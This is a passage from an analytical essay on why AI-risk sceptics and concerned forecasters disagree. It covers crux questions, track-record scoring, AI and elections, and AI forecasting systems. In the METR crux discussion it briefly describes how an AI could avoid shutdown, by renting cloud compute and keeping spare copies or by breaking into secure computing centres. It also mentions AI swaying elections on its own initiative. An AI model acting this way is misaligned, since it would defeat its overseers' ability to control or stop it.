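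A sceptic starts at 1% and also finds a crux with a 20% chance of a yes. This time a yes raises the estimate to 3.37%, while a no lowers it to 0.41%. The changes are much smaller in percentage points, but the crux provides nearly 10% of the information in a perfect answer, because someone at 1% has less uncertainty to resolve. In each group, at least half the participants had a favourite question about as informative as the one in their group's example.

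The two groups found different questions most informative. Apart from changes of mind among their own peers, the concerned participants would learn most from a war between major powers, a solution in principle to alignment, or proof that AI can survive outside human control. Sceptics would learn more from finding out whether a technology able to kill everyone was on its way. Six questions made no difference to the median participant in either group, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require testing of AI before release.

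One of the sceptics' most informative questions was whether, by 2030, an AI system would be found to have changed or heavily influenced a democratic election on its own initiative. According to the report's tables, the median sceptic gave this a 0.3% chance, and a yes would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. (The report's text gives 0.4% and 1.5%.) The median concerned participant gave it a 2% chance and thought it would hardly change their estimate. But the question excludes cases where people use AI to win votes, which is the most familiar form of persuasion risk.

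### Why the best shared crux would barely narrow the gap

A question can be informative to both sides without bringing them closer together, so the researchers also calculated its value of discrimination, which is how much the answer should reduce two people's disagreement. They measured disagreement by adding D in both directions, then subtracted the disagreement expected after the answer from the current disagreement. A negative result means the answer would probably increase their disagreement.

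They did this for all 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The best question was about METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For 49 of the pairs, this question would reduce disagreement more than any other that resolves by 2030. The pair in the middle of the ranking, who have the aliases Blake and Yael in the report, answered like this:

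| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The gap would widen if the answer were yes and narrow if it were no. The researchers weighted the two outcomes using a 22.2% chance of a yes, the figure they got from the geometric mean of Blake's and Yael's odds. They report that the gap would shrink on average from 22.7 points to 21.5. They seem to have applied the 5.35% reduction in the logarithmic measure to the gap itself, since a plain average of the last two rows is 21.7. By either figure, the best shared crux would close only about one point of the gap.

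The figure is small partly because of how it is calculated. Weighted by Yael's own 31.5% chance of a yes, Yael's two possible estimates average 22.9%, which is where Yael started. Blake's estimates, weighted by Blake's own chance of a yes, also average to Blake's starting point. Neither expects to move towards the other. The calculation shows some narrowing only because it uses a combined chance of a yes, which is lower than Yael's. If both had given the same chance, the expected gap in percentage points could not have shrunk, however dramatic the event.

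A question can bring two people's estimates closer only if they disagree about the answer. It could settle a large dispute only if one person were almost sure of a yes, the other were almost sure of a no, and both agreed on what each answer would mean. Disagreements that simple are rare, because people who agree on what every answer would mean should already have similar estimates unless they are split on a question like that. One pair came closer to this pattern than Blake and Yael did. A concerned participant gave the METR question a 55% chance of a yes and a sceptic gave it 1%, and learning the answer should remove 23% of their disagreement.

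The sceptics' low estimates also limit how much they can expect their views to change. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't think there is more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or more, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the full 0.1%.

The worst question for agreement was whether three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of the risk. One concerned participant would lower their own estimate from 30% to 15% if the researchers did, and raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. The sceptic paired with this participant put the risk at one in a billion and would not change that estimate either way. Both expected that the researchers would not say this, so they also expected the gap between them to widen.

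Each of these figures is for a single question. Resolving several cruxes together might close much more of the gap, but the organisers didn't ask for estimates that assumed more than one answer, and the answers are surely correlated.

### Longer-term expectations and worldviews

Both groups thought very capable AI was likely by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by then, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the groups disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, about four centuries before the sceptics' median. Sceptics expected slow progress in robotics and a long tail of tasks that would still need people. They also gave a 20% chance to a decision not to use the technology widely, compared with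 4% from the concerned group.

The two sides differed most over motive. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the sceptics' was about 0.02%. Sceptics pointed out that an AI system could have any of a vast number of goals, few of which require killing everyone. Concerned participants replied that almost any ambitious goal takes resources that humans also need.

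When the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, the groups' totals over 1,000 years were similar, but they expected the harm at different times:

| Chance of a bad outcome from AI | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |

This is good evidence for the third explanation, different long-term expectations, though they don't explain everything. The organisers also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics' median was 1% and the other side's was 32%, so the disagreement wasn't just about whether a few people in remote places would survive.

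Forecasts of economic growth show how hard it is to separate what people expect from how they interpret it. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. But of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would signal higher risk, eight thought it would signal lower risk, and four saw no difference. Some reasoned that AI able to produce such growth would be powerful enough to be dangerous, while others reasoned that growth that fast would mean AI was under control.

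The evidence for the fourth explanation, different worldviews, is thinner. It consists mainly of what participants wrote about theory and precedent, and of whom they trusted. A change of mind among alignment researchers was one of the most informative cruxes for the concerned group but was uninformative for the median sceptic. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the groups not only lack shared facts but also distrust each other's reasoning. That is plausible, but the case for a general difference in worldview would be much stronger if the same people split the same way on subjects other than AI, which the study didn't test.

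### An early answer to one crux

At least one of the cruxes now appears to be answered. It was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the open problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list, or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge proved it with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain proof-checking software, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). To count, the key pieces of the solution must have come from prompts to an AI system. A panel of experts decides, but the answer should clearly be yes.

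The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. Judging by their 2023 forecasts, it should barely affect the dispute. The median concerned participant expected to put the risk at 20% after a yes and 23.75% after a no, and the median sceptic at 0.12% after a yes and 0.10% after a no. *Improving judgments of existential risk* argues that short-range questions help only if the events are real precursors of the long-range danger. Most participants evidently didn't see a famous proof as one. They might think differently after seeing it arrive more than three years before the deadline, since they weren't asked what an early yes would mean.

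The METR question is harder to settle early. It could resolve to yes at any time, but the answer that would narrow the gap is no, which can't come before the end of 2030. An online commenter also pointed out that "avoiding being shut down" could mean renting computers from several cloud companies and keeping a spare copy on each, or it could mean breaking into secure computing centres, which is much harder. The two sides could therefore still disagree about whether the answer was yes.

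### How far to trust the result

The project is strong evidence that eight weeks of serious argument can fail to produce agreement, but weaker evidence about how informed people in general would respond. The organisers chose sceptics who had already spent four months hearing the case for concern in 2022 and still gave estimates below 1%, so such arguments had already failed to move them. The project also had no control group that followed the news without taking part, so we can't tell how much of the small convergence came from the discussions.

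Open Philanthropy funded the project, helped to recruit the concerned participants, and was to supply researchers to judge whether AI had caused a catastrophe. The choice of judges hardly matters for a catastrophe that nobody would survive, but Open Philanthropy's researchers were also to judge several of the cruxes. A second project that recruited through other channels, such as computer science departments and insurance companies, might find different cruxes.

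The difference in hours is harder to interpret. Sceptics had extra reading and were more likely to meet deadlines, while concerned participants may have needed less time because they already knew the subject. But if effort made people more persuadable, the sceptics should have changed their views more than they did.

With 11 people in each group, replacing one or two could also have changed the ranking of many questions. When the researchers repeatedly drew new groups at random from the actual participants, the concerned group's top few questions stayed near the top, but much of the sceptics' ranking was noise.

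The most serious doubt is whether people know what would change their minds. One question was about two AI disasters, the second much larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said a yes would raise their estimate of the risk to 37%. After an hour, the median answer was 17%, which was below the group's starting estimate, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but three lowered theirs during the project because politicians had begun to take the risk seriously.

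All of these forecasts date from the spring of 2023, before researchers had run the large experiments on AI persuasion. A participant who has since read the results might choose different cruxes.

### Other attempts to find common ground

Opponents have also tried simpler formats. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and other *AI 2027* authors published a joint statement with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research, while *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will transform society much more gradually. The two sides agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that AI companies should be more transparent. The statement is more useful to a legislator than a value of discrimination, because it identifies policies that both sides would accept. But it doesn't commit anyone to changing their mind if a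 particular event occurs.

Kokotajlo also took part in an "anti-debate" with the policy writer Dean Ball on whether governments should regulate advanced AI. Boeree explains the format in *Anti Debate: Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI Policy*. After a conventional debate, each speaker had to make the best case for the other's view, criticise their own, and look for a solution that combined the two. The format tests in public how well each speaker understands the other's view, much as the institute's video calls did in private, but it produces no forecasts to check later.

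Among the projects that Isch and colleagues list, the closest to AI persuasion is about misinformation. Cameron Martel and colleagues disagreed about accuracy prompts, which are short reminders to consider whether a headline is true before sharing it. One team thought the prompts worked across the political spectrum, while the other doubted that they did much for American conservatives. Together they analysed data from 21 experiments, with nearly 28,000 participants, in 70 ways. The prompts improved what Republicans chose to share in all 70 analyses, but in half of them the effect was significantly weaker than for Democrats. Each team had been partly right, and they still disagreed about which analyses to prefer.

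### Planning a collaboration on persuasion

Martel and colleagues could settle so much because they were arguing about a measured effect. A collaboration on AI persuasion would also have to connect its measurements to a later harm. Suppose the two sides choose this final question: will AI persuasion end competitive elections in any of the world's ten largest democracies by 2040? The worried side says 10% and the sceptical side says 0.5%. They consider three cruxes, worded so that a yes is bad news. The first two use experiments suggested earlier:

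- **Field effect.** Does the trial of AI text conversations on a local ballot question find an average shift of at least two points?
- **Competition.** When two equally capable systems argue opposite sides to the same people, does the one that goes first keep at least half of its effect?
- **Detection.** Researchers secretly bias ten of 20 chatbots, each strongly enough to shift its users' opinions by two points. Do independent auditors fail to identify at least three of the ten within a month?

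With invented but coherent answers, and the same method of combining the two sides' chances of a yes, the expected gaps would be:

| | Chance of a yes (worried / sceptical) | Worried side's risk if yes / no | Sceptical side's risk if yes / no | Expected gap (now 9.5 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field effect | 70% / 10% | 13% / 3% | 3.2% / 0.2% | 5.2 |
| Competition | 50% / 50% | 14% / 6% | 0.7% / 0.3% | 9.5 |
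| Detection | 60% / 20% | 12% / 7% | 1.3% / 0.3% | 8.2 |

On these numbers, the field trial is by far the best choice for narrowing the gap between the two sides. Both sides would learn something from the competition experiment, but they expect the same result, so they have no reason to think it would bring their views closer. The sides should therefore write down their forecasts before deciding which experiment to fund.

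They would also have to settle some details that either side could otherwise use as excuses. They would need to agree on which model to use and how long the result would count, since a weak effect from a 2027 model might be little evidence about models in 2030. They would also need to decide whether to tell voters that they are talking to an AI system. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports that people who believed their debate opponent was an AI moved further towards its position than those who believed it was human, whereas a sceptic might expect disclosure to weaken the effect. That was only a correlation, and people may have been more likely to suspect an AI when they had lost the argument. The collaborators could test the effect of disclosure by choosing at random which voters to tell.

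The conditional forecasts need equally careful wording. "What is the risk if the trial finds a large effect?" could mean the risk in a world where such effects turn out to be possible, or the risk after governments have read the result and passed new laws. Rosenberg and colleagues found that their question was similarly ambiguous, though they think most participants took everything into account.

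Finally, the two sides would need an arbiter they both trust and a written agreement to publish whatever the result. Isch and colleagues describe an arbiter who hid from herself which experimental condition was which until she had analysed the data and written up the results. In a persuasion trial, that would stop an arbiter from judging a two-point shift differently depending on which side it helped.

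## Why track records have not settled the matter

Instead of waiting for such a trial, people could check which side has made better forecasts so far and believe that side about the long-term risk too. This works only if one side has clearly forecast better, and if forecasting well over a few years takes the same skill as judging the chance of a catastrophe.

### Scoring the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, covering bioweapons, nuclear weapons, green technology and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so the participants had some skill.

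Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't beat the trend rule.

Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. These are the probabilities they gave to four things that happened:

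| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each question, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The same general improvement in language models led to all four results, so it is safer to treat them as one surprise, which is perhaps 3 to 1 evidence for the experts' view of AI progress. If the results were independent, together they would be 65 to 1 evidence for that view.

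The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate. A sceptic can therefore still argue that experts tend to overestimate progress in their own field.

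The institute also tested whether accurate forecasters hold different views about long-term risk from less accurate ones. It sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions, then compared the groups' median estimates of each risk by 2100. It calculated 95% confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means redrawing each group many times at random from its own members to see how much the median moves. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

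An outsider could therefore have inferred almost nothing about whether someone was worried from how well that person had forecast up to 2025. This doesn't show that the two sides are equally right about 2100. Each of the four groups had at most about 40 people, whose estimates differed by orders of magnitude, so the medians are imprecise. Even with all 169 participants, the test would probably have missed a true correlation of 0.1. The accuracy score also combines questions about AI with questions on subjects such as hydrogen prices, which may have little to do with judging AI.

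More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A yes would favour the experts' forecast by a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters' by only 1.09 to 1.

### Later forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters had also underestimated AI before the tournament. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an exercise run by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, in which both experts and superforecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests such as MATH.

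It has continued since. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and himself. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had been furthest off and that experts had done better but were still too slow. Company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic. By his estimate, things they expected within six months took between six and 18. Some of his examples are:

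| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| A famous unsolved problem in mathematics | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | Solved in 2026 |

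Todd's own forecasts for the first two were higher than those of most other people on the LEAP panel. He thinks he erred partly because he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He also judges that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes that scenario one of the most accurate forecasts he reviewed. His review is less rigorous than the scoring of the tournament because he chose which forecasts to include, though he judged his own forecasts harshly.

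These results should make anyone whose views relied on slow AI progress less confident. But Todd also reports that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. So some of the people who badly underestimated AI's capabilities were accurate about its economic effects.

### Being right about capabilities

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities because they let us track who predicts AI progress well and hold forecasters accountable. That is a good reason to collect forecasts of AI progress, but a track record on progress helps less with forecasts of harm, because people who expect the same progress can disagree completely about the danger.

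The two sides in the 2023 project, for example, gave almost the same chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. Their scores on that question would therefore be almost the same, even though their estimates of the risk of catastrophe were far apart.

Faster progress can still be a reason to raise an estimate of risk. In the LEAP survey, the experts' estimates for 2050 and 2100 were five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. A sceptic who had assumed slow progress and accepted that ratio might raise their estimate from 0.12% to 0.6%. The concerned group's estimate of 20% would still be more than 30 times as high.

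Forecasts of the harm itself are hard to score because catastrophes are rare on almost everyone's view. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.01%. The first expects a quiet year with 99% probability and the second with 99.99%. A quiet year therefore favours the lower estimate by a ratio of 0.9999 to 0.99, or about 1.01 to 1. For someone who starts out undecided between the two, quiet years add up like this:

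| Quiet years in a row | Likelihood ratio for the lower estimate | Probability that the lower estimate is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 50.2% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 100 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 232 | 10 | 91% |
| 463 | 100 | 99% |

It would take 463 independent years without a catastrophe to produce 100-to-1 evidence for the lower estimate, while a single catastrophe would provide equally strong evidence for the higher one.

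Even this calculation overstates the evidence from quiet years, because it assumes that the risk is the same every year. Most worried people expect the danger to grow as AI becomes more capable, so they predicted quiet years in the early 2020s with more confidence than the calculation assumes. A quiet 2026 is almost no evidence against a forecast of a 0.01% risk that year and a 2% risk in 2035.

Elections provide cases faster. If 50 countries held a national election every year, 463 elections would take a little over nine years. But voters in many of those countries use the same few chatbots, so the elections wouldn't be fully independent. And if investigators noticed only half the results that AI had changed, the number of elections needed would double to about 930.

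### What happened in the 2024 elections

Before the 2024 elections, many people predicted serious harm from AI. The World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the world's most severe short-term risk and warned that AI was making them worse. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted otherwise, arguing that AI lowers the cost of producing false content but not of distributing it.

Deepfakes are realistic images, recordings or videos made with AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases in a database of AI use in elections worldwide. For the other 39, it estimated that someone could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. In the United States, the News Literacy Project found seven times as many "cheap fakes", made by ordinary editing or by showing real footage out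 of context, as AI-generated items.

Other evidence points the same way. *‘Not the AI election’* (Tuquero, 2024) cites Meta's figure that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about elections, politics and social issues that fact-checkers rated on its platforms. American intelligence officials judged that AI had not revolutionised foreign influence operations, which more often hired actors for staged videos. The best-known AI incident was a robocall that a street magician made in 20 minutes for $1. It imitated President Biden and told people in New Hampshire not to vote.

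Narayanan and Kapoor deserve more credit than someone who predicted only that nothing would happen, because they said in advance that the main obstacle would be reaching people, and later experiments supported this. But they were judging their own prediction, and they counted known fakes instead of measuring effects on votes. They acknowledge that the database may have many gaps. It would also be a poor record of private conversations with a persuasive chatbot, which leave little public trace.

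The warnings may also partly explain why so little happened. Sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections, and the Federal Communications Commission banned AI voices in robocalls within days of the fake Biden call. AI companies say their systems refused hundreds of thousands of requests for images of candidates. Experts who spoke to Tuquero thought these measures had helped, but none of them compared states with and without such laws, which would have been much better evidence.

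### The 2026 midterms

The warnings returned two years later, when The Fulcrum published *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) a month before the US midterm elections. By then campaigns were using AI openly, though Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, noted that many of the ads didn't disclose their use of AI. Two weeks later, Walker (2026), in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*, reported a higher total and said that Republican campaigns had made the vast majority of the ads.

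Republicans then lost heavily. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) points out that James Talarico, one of the candidates deepfakes targeted most, won the Texas Senate race. But no one seems to have published a measurement of how the advertisements affected votes, and Talarico might have won by more without them. Even if they had no more effect than ordinary advertisements, we would learn little about chatbots, which can answer a voter's objections.

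Chatbots still had limited reach. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults had used one for information about the 2026 election. That is between the 1% and 30% used in the earlier calculation of how far AI could shift an electorate. Most people who ask chatbots about politics want facts rather than advice on how to vote, so a campaign could not have tried to persuade all of the 8%.

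The same autumn brought some evidence that the difficulty of distribution will not always hold AI propaganda back. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated stories by seven imaginary reporters in news outlets around the world. The operatives used ChatGPT to write the stories, and legitimate outlets published some before OpenAI stopped the operation. Getting into those outlets solved part of the distribution problem, though nobody has shown that the stories changed readers' minds.

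### Why a quiet election is weak evidence

Suppose three people had forecast whether AI would visibly change the winner of the 2024 presidential election. An alarmed commentator said 50%, a cautious researcher 2% and a sceptic 0.1%. AI did not visibly change the winner, which favours the sceptic over the commentator by 2 to 1, but over the researcher by only 1.02 to 1. The result counts heavily against people who confidently predicted disaster, but many who take persuasion risk seriously never did. The World Economic Forum's ranking of risks by severity can't be scored this way because it doesn't give a probability.

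Quiet elections don't support the higher estimate either. If people attribute every quiet election to good safeguards or immature technology, no number of them can count as evidence against the danger. People who credit the safeguards should say beforehand what they expect to happen where safeguards are weak.

Election results may also fail to show the harm. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts worry voters will start to doubt real material as well as believe fakes. In 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a real picture of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated. If claims like this slowly weakened people's trust in evidence, every election could still have the same winner as it would have without AI.

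One election is also an unreliable guide to the next, because the technology changes. *Postmortem of AI ads* (Javaid, 2026) reports that data from this election cycle will help target future advertisements at very specific audiences. That change may matter little, because personal information added less than half a point to AI's effect in the large British experiments. Cheaper ways to start conversations with voters would matter more.

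### AI forecasters as referees

A forecaster outside both camps might settle the dispute if human track records can't. The most serious attempt to build one is the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the project that Harford described. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced it in September. Four leading AI models each estimate the chance that AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity, and AIRO's dashboard shows the median.

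At launch the median was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The four models' figures for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). The institute repeats the exercise every week, which may be why Harford gave a figure of under 5% for 2050.

The case for trusting these forecasts rests on AI's record with short-range questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its main test. For the first time, one system ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites. AI systems can also answer thousands of questions without tiring, which human forecasters cannot do, so the institute's *Automated AI Risk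 Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) presents the AI forecasts as a supplement to human ones.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. The human forecasts in the comparison come from a single exercise in 2024, in which the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. The institute has to extrapolate from that exercise to judge performance on new questions, and acknowledges that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time.

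Another objection is that the systems may be copying market prices. On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, and an earlier model's answers correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the market price. That includes the superforecasters' median, so the result doesn't show that humans are better. But a system that does well by staying close to a good market price has nothing comparable to follow on a question about catastrophe in 2050.

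A contest with current human opponents gives better evidence that AI systems can match human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, effectively a tie. A year earlier the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. On questions that resolve within months, the best AI systems are about as good as very good human forecasters.

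Developers build that skill by checking thousands of short-range forecasts against outcomes and correcting the system when it is overconfident. They can't do this for AI catastrophes, because none has occurred. AIRO puts the risk at 0.01% for the first 12 months, so a year without a catastrophe will be almost no evidence about its 6% estimate for 2050.

The models may also be repeating what people have written. They learned from human text, and for AIRO they search the web before answering. Their estimates are strikingly close to those of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, who answered nearly the same question:

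| AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament's AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AIRO, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

This could be a coincidence, since the models could also have found the LEAP experts' newer and lower estimates, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, but their answers didn't match those. Still, anyone who already trusted the 2022 experts should be wary of counting AIRO as a second, independent opinion. The four models aren't independent of one another either, because two come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Both companies have a commercial interest in what people believe about AI risk, and how they train their models could influence the answers even if nobody intended it to.

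### What researchers want to test next

Conditional forecasting is one of several abilities that good scores on ordinary questions don't establish, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026), which draws on conversations with the institute's staff. About a year earlier, the institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary questions. Staff expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test. AIRO already publishes conditional forecasts. Its estimate of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 on the assumption that AI capabilities would advance faster over the next six months than each model had forecast. Every crux in the 2023 project also depends on conditional forecasts, so an AI forecaster that handles them badly would be little use in choosing between cruxes.

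Causal forecasting is harder still. Countries that pass strict laws on AI propaganda may do so because they already have a serious problem with it. A forecaster could then correctly predict more propaganda in countries with strict laws, even if the laws reduce it. The institute is studying causal forecasting with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. They can do this many times from the same position, which is impossible with an election.

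Alexander also asks whether AI can forecast AI. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and Todd reports that AI solved one in September. If an AI used to settle disagreements about risk tends to underestimate AI progress, as humans do, it may also underestimate any danger that depends on that progress.

AI forecasters could also take a test of small probabilities that is impractical for people. Researchers could ask a system about several hundred thousand unrelated events that will resolve within a year, such as particular bridges closing or particular ministers resigning, and select 50,000 to which it gave a 0.1% chance. About 50 of those events should happen if the system is well calibrated, but only about five if the true rate is 0.01%. The questions would have to be about the future, because the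 system may already have had access to the answers about past events. Passing would show that the system can distinguish rare events from very rare ones when there are many similar cases. There are no such cases for an AI-caused catastrophe, so a sceptic and a worried person could both accept the result and still disagree about whether to believe the 6%.
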